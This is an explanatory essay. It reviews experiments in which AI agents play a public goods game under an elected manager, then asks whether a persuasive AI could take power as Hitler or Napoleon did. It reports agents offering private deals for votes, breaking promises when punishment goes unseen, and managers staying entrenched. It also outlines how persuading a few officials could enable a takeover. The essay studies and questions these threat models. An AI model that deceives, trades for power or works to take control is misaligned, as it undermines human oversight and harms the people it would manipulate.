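Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In most versions one of them was a manager, who could see what each agent had contributed and spend tokens to punish or reward them. In some versions the agents elected the manager every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private messages. All five agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings.

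Having a manager greatly increased cooperation in the least cooperative models. Without a manager or any communication, Grok contributed something in 16 percent of decisions, but with a manager it contributed in every decision. Punishment had a similar effect on Fehr and Gächter's human players. Grok was also a good manager, so an AI that shirks as a worker can still make others cooperate.

Paying the manager a salary led to more private bargaining for votes. The table gives the number of deals offered per 100 decisions.

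| Model | Without a salary | With a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

An agent told to maximise its earnings has a reason to seek a better-paid job, so these offers are not evidence of a preference for power. They do show that models that behave identically in one job may behave differently when the incentives change. The agents were also unreliable partners. The two sides kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish.

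Seyedin and colleagues then reduced oversight by hiding the manager's punishments from everyone except the agent punished, or by concealing the punisher's identity even from that agent. When punishment was anonymous, the share of promises about contributions that were broken rose from zero to 2 percent for Claude, 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 4.3 percent for Grok. In every condition, DeepSeek broke no promises and Qwen broke about 21 percent.

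These changes are too small to rely on, because each condition had only five trials and the researchers did not estimate how much results varied by chance. The measure also counts lies by all the agents, although only the manager's actions became harder to see. A better experiment would follow Hoeft and Mill's study of people and test whether *managers* punish unfairly when nobody can see them do it.

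Elections rarely removed a manager. In groups of copies of one model, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. In groups of different models, challengers won 4 of 48, and each time either Grok replaced Claude or Claude replaced Grok. Seyedin and colleagues regard this as entrenchment and point out that challengers split the opposing vote.

But the agents may have had little reason to change managers. A challenger that is a copy of the incumbent will probably govern the same way, and cooperation in the mixed groups was already close to 100 percent. An election restrains a manager only if voters would remove a bad one, and testing that would require giving the agents an obviously bad manager.

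Both studies put AI agents in small games where the rules had already given one of them power. The studies can show which models take advantage of power they are given, but not whether an AI working in the real world would try to gain it.

### Could an AI do what Hitler and Napoleon did?

Hitler and Napoleon each started with one human mind and no great fortune, and came to rule a nation because other people fought, voted and worked for them. Some people who worry about AI therefore argue that an AI more persuasive than they were could take power the same way, without a robot army or weapons of its own.

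Sceptics reply that neither Napoleon nor Hitler succeeded by persuasion alone. By the time of his coup in 1799, Napoleon was a famous general with soldiers at hand, and his brother presided over one of the two legislative chambers. Hitler was helped by an economic depression, a party with its own paramilitary force, and conservatives who thought they could use him. The best study of his campaign speeches found that most had almost no effect on the vote.

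We also can't infer much about the odds of this kind of takeover from two successes. Hitler and Napoleon prove only that it is possible. In January 1889 General Georges Boulanger won a Paris by-election by a huge margin, and supporters urged him to seize power that night. He hesitated, and a few weeks later he fled to Belgium. Few people outside France remember him, or the many others who had a following and a crisis but failed to take power.

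An AI would have some advantages over all of these leaders. It could talk to millions of people at once and adapt its arguments to each one. Several published experiments have found chatbots at least as persuasive as human persuaders. An AI could also learn from its failures, which a general in exile seldom has the chance to do.

These results make it hard to maintain that people will always be more persuasive than AI. But changing one's mind in an experiment is much easier than joining a coup, which may get a person shot. An AI seeking power would also have rivals who argued against it. Radio hurt the Nazis while their rivals controlled it and helped them after they took it over. A persuasive AI would therefore be most dangerous if one group had much better AI than everyone else, because many groups with AI of similar quality could answer each other's arguments.

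Public opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. Hitler lost votes in November 1932 and became chancellor two months later because a few men around Hindenburg changed their minds. Suppose a takeover needs the agreement of five officials, and a skilled human has a 30 percent chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, he has about a one-in-400 chance of persuading all five. An AI with a 60 percent chance of persuading each official would have about a one-in-13 chance. Real officials watch one another, so the true figures would differ, but a modest advantage in persuasion can matter a great deal when only a few people have to agree. An AI that ministers already consult every day would have access to those people from the start.
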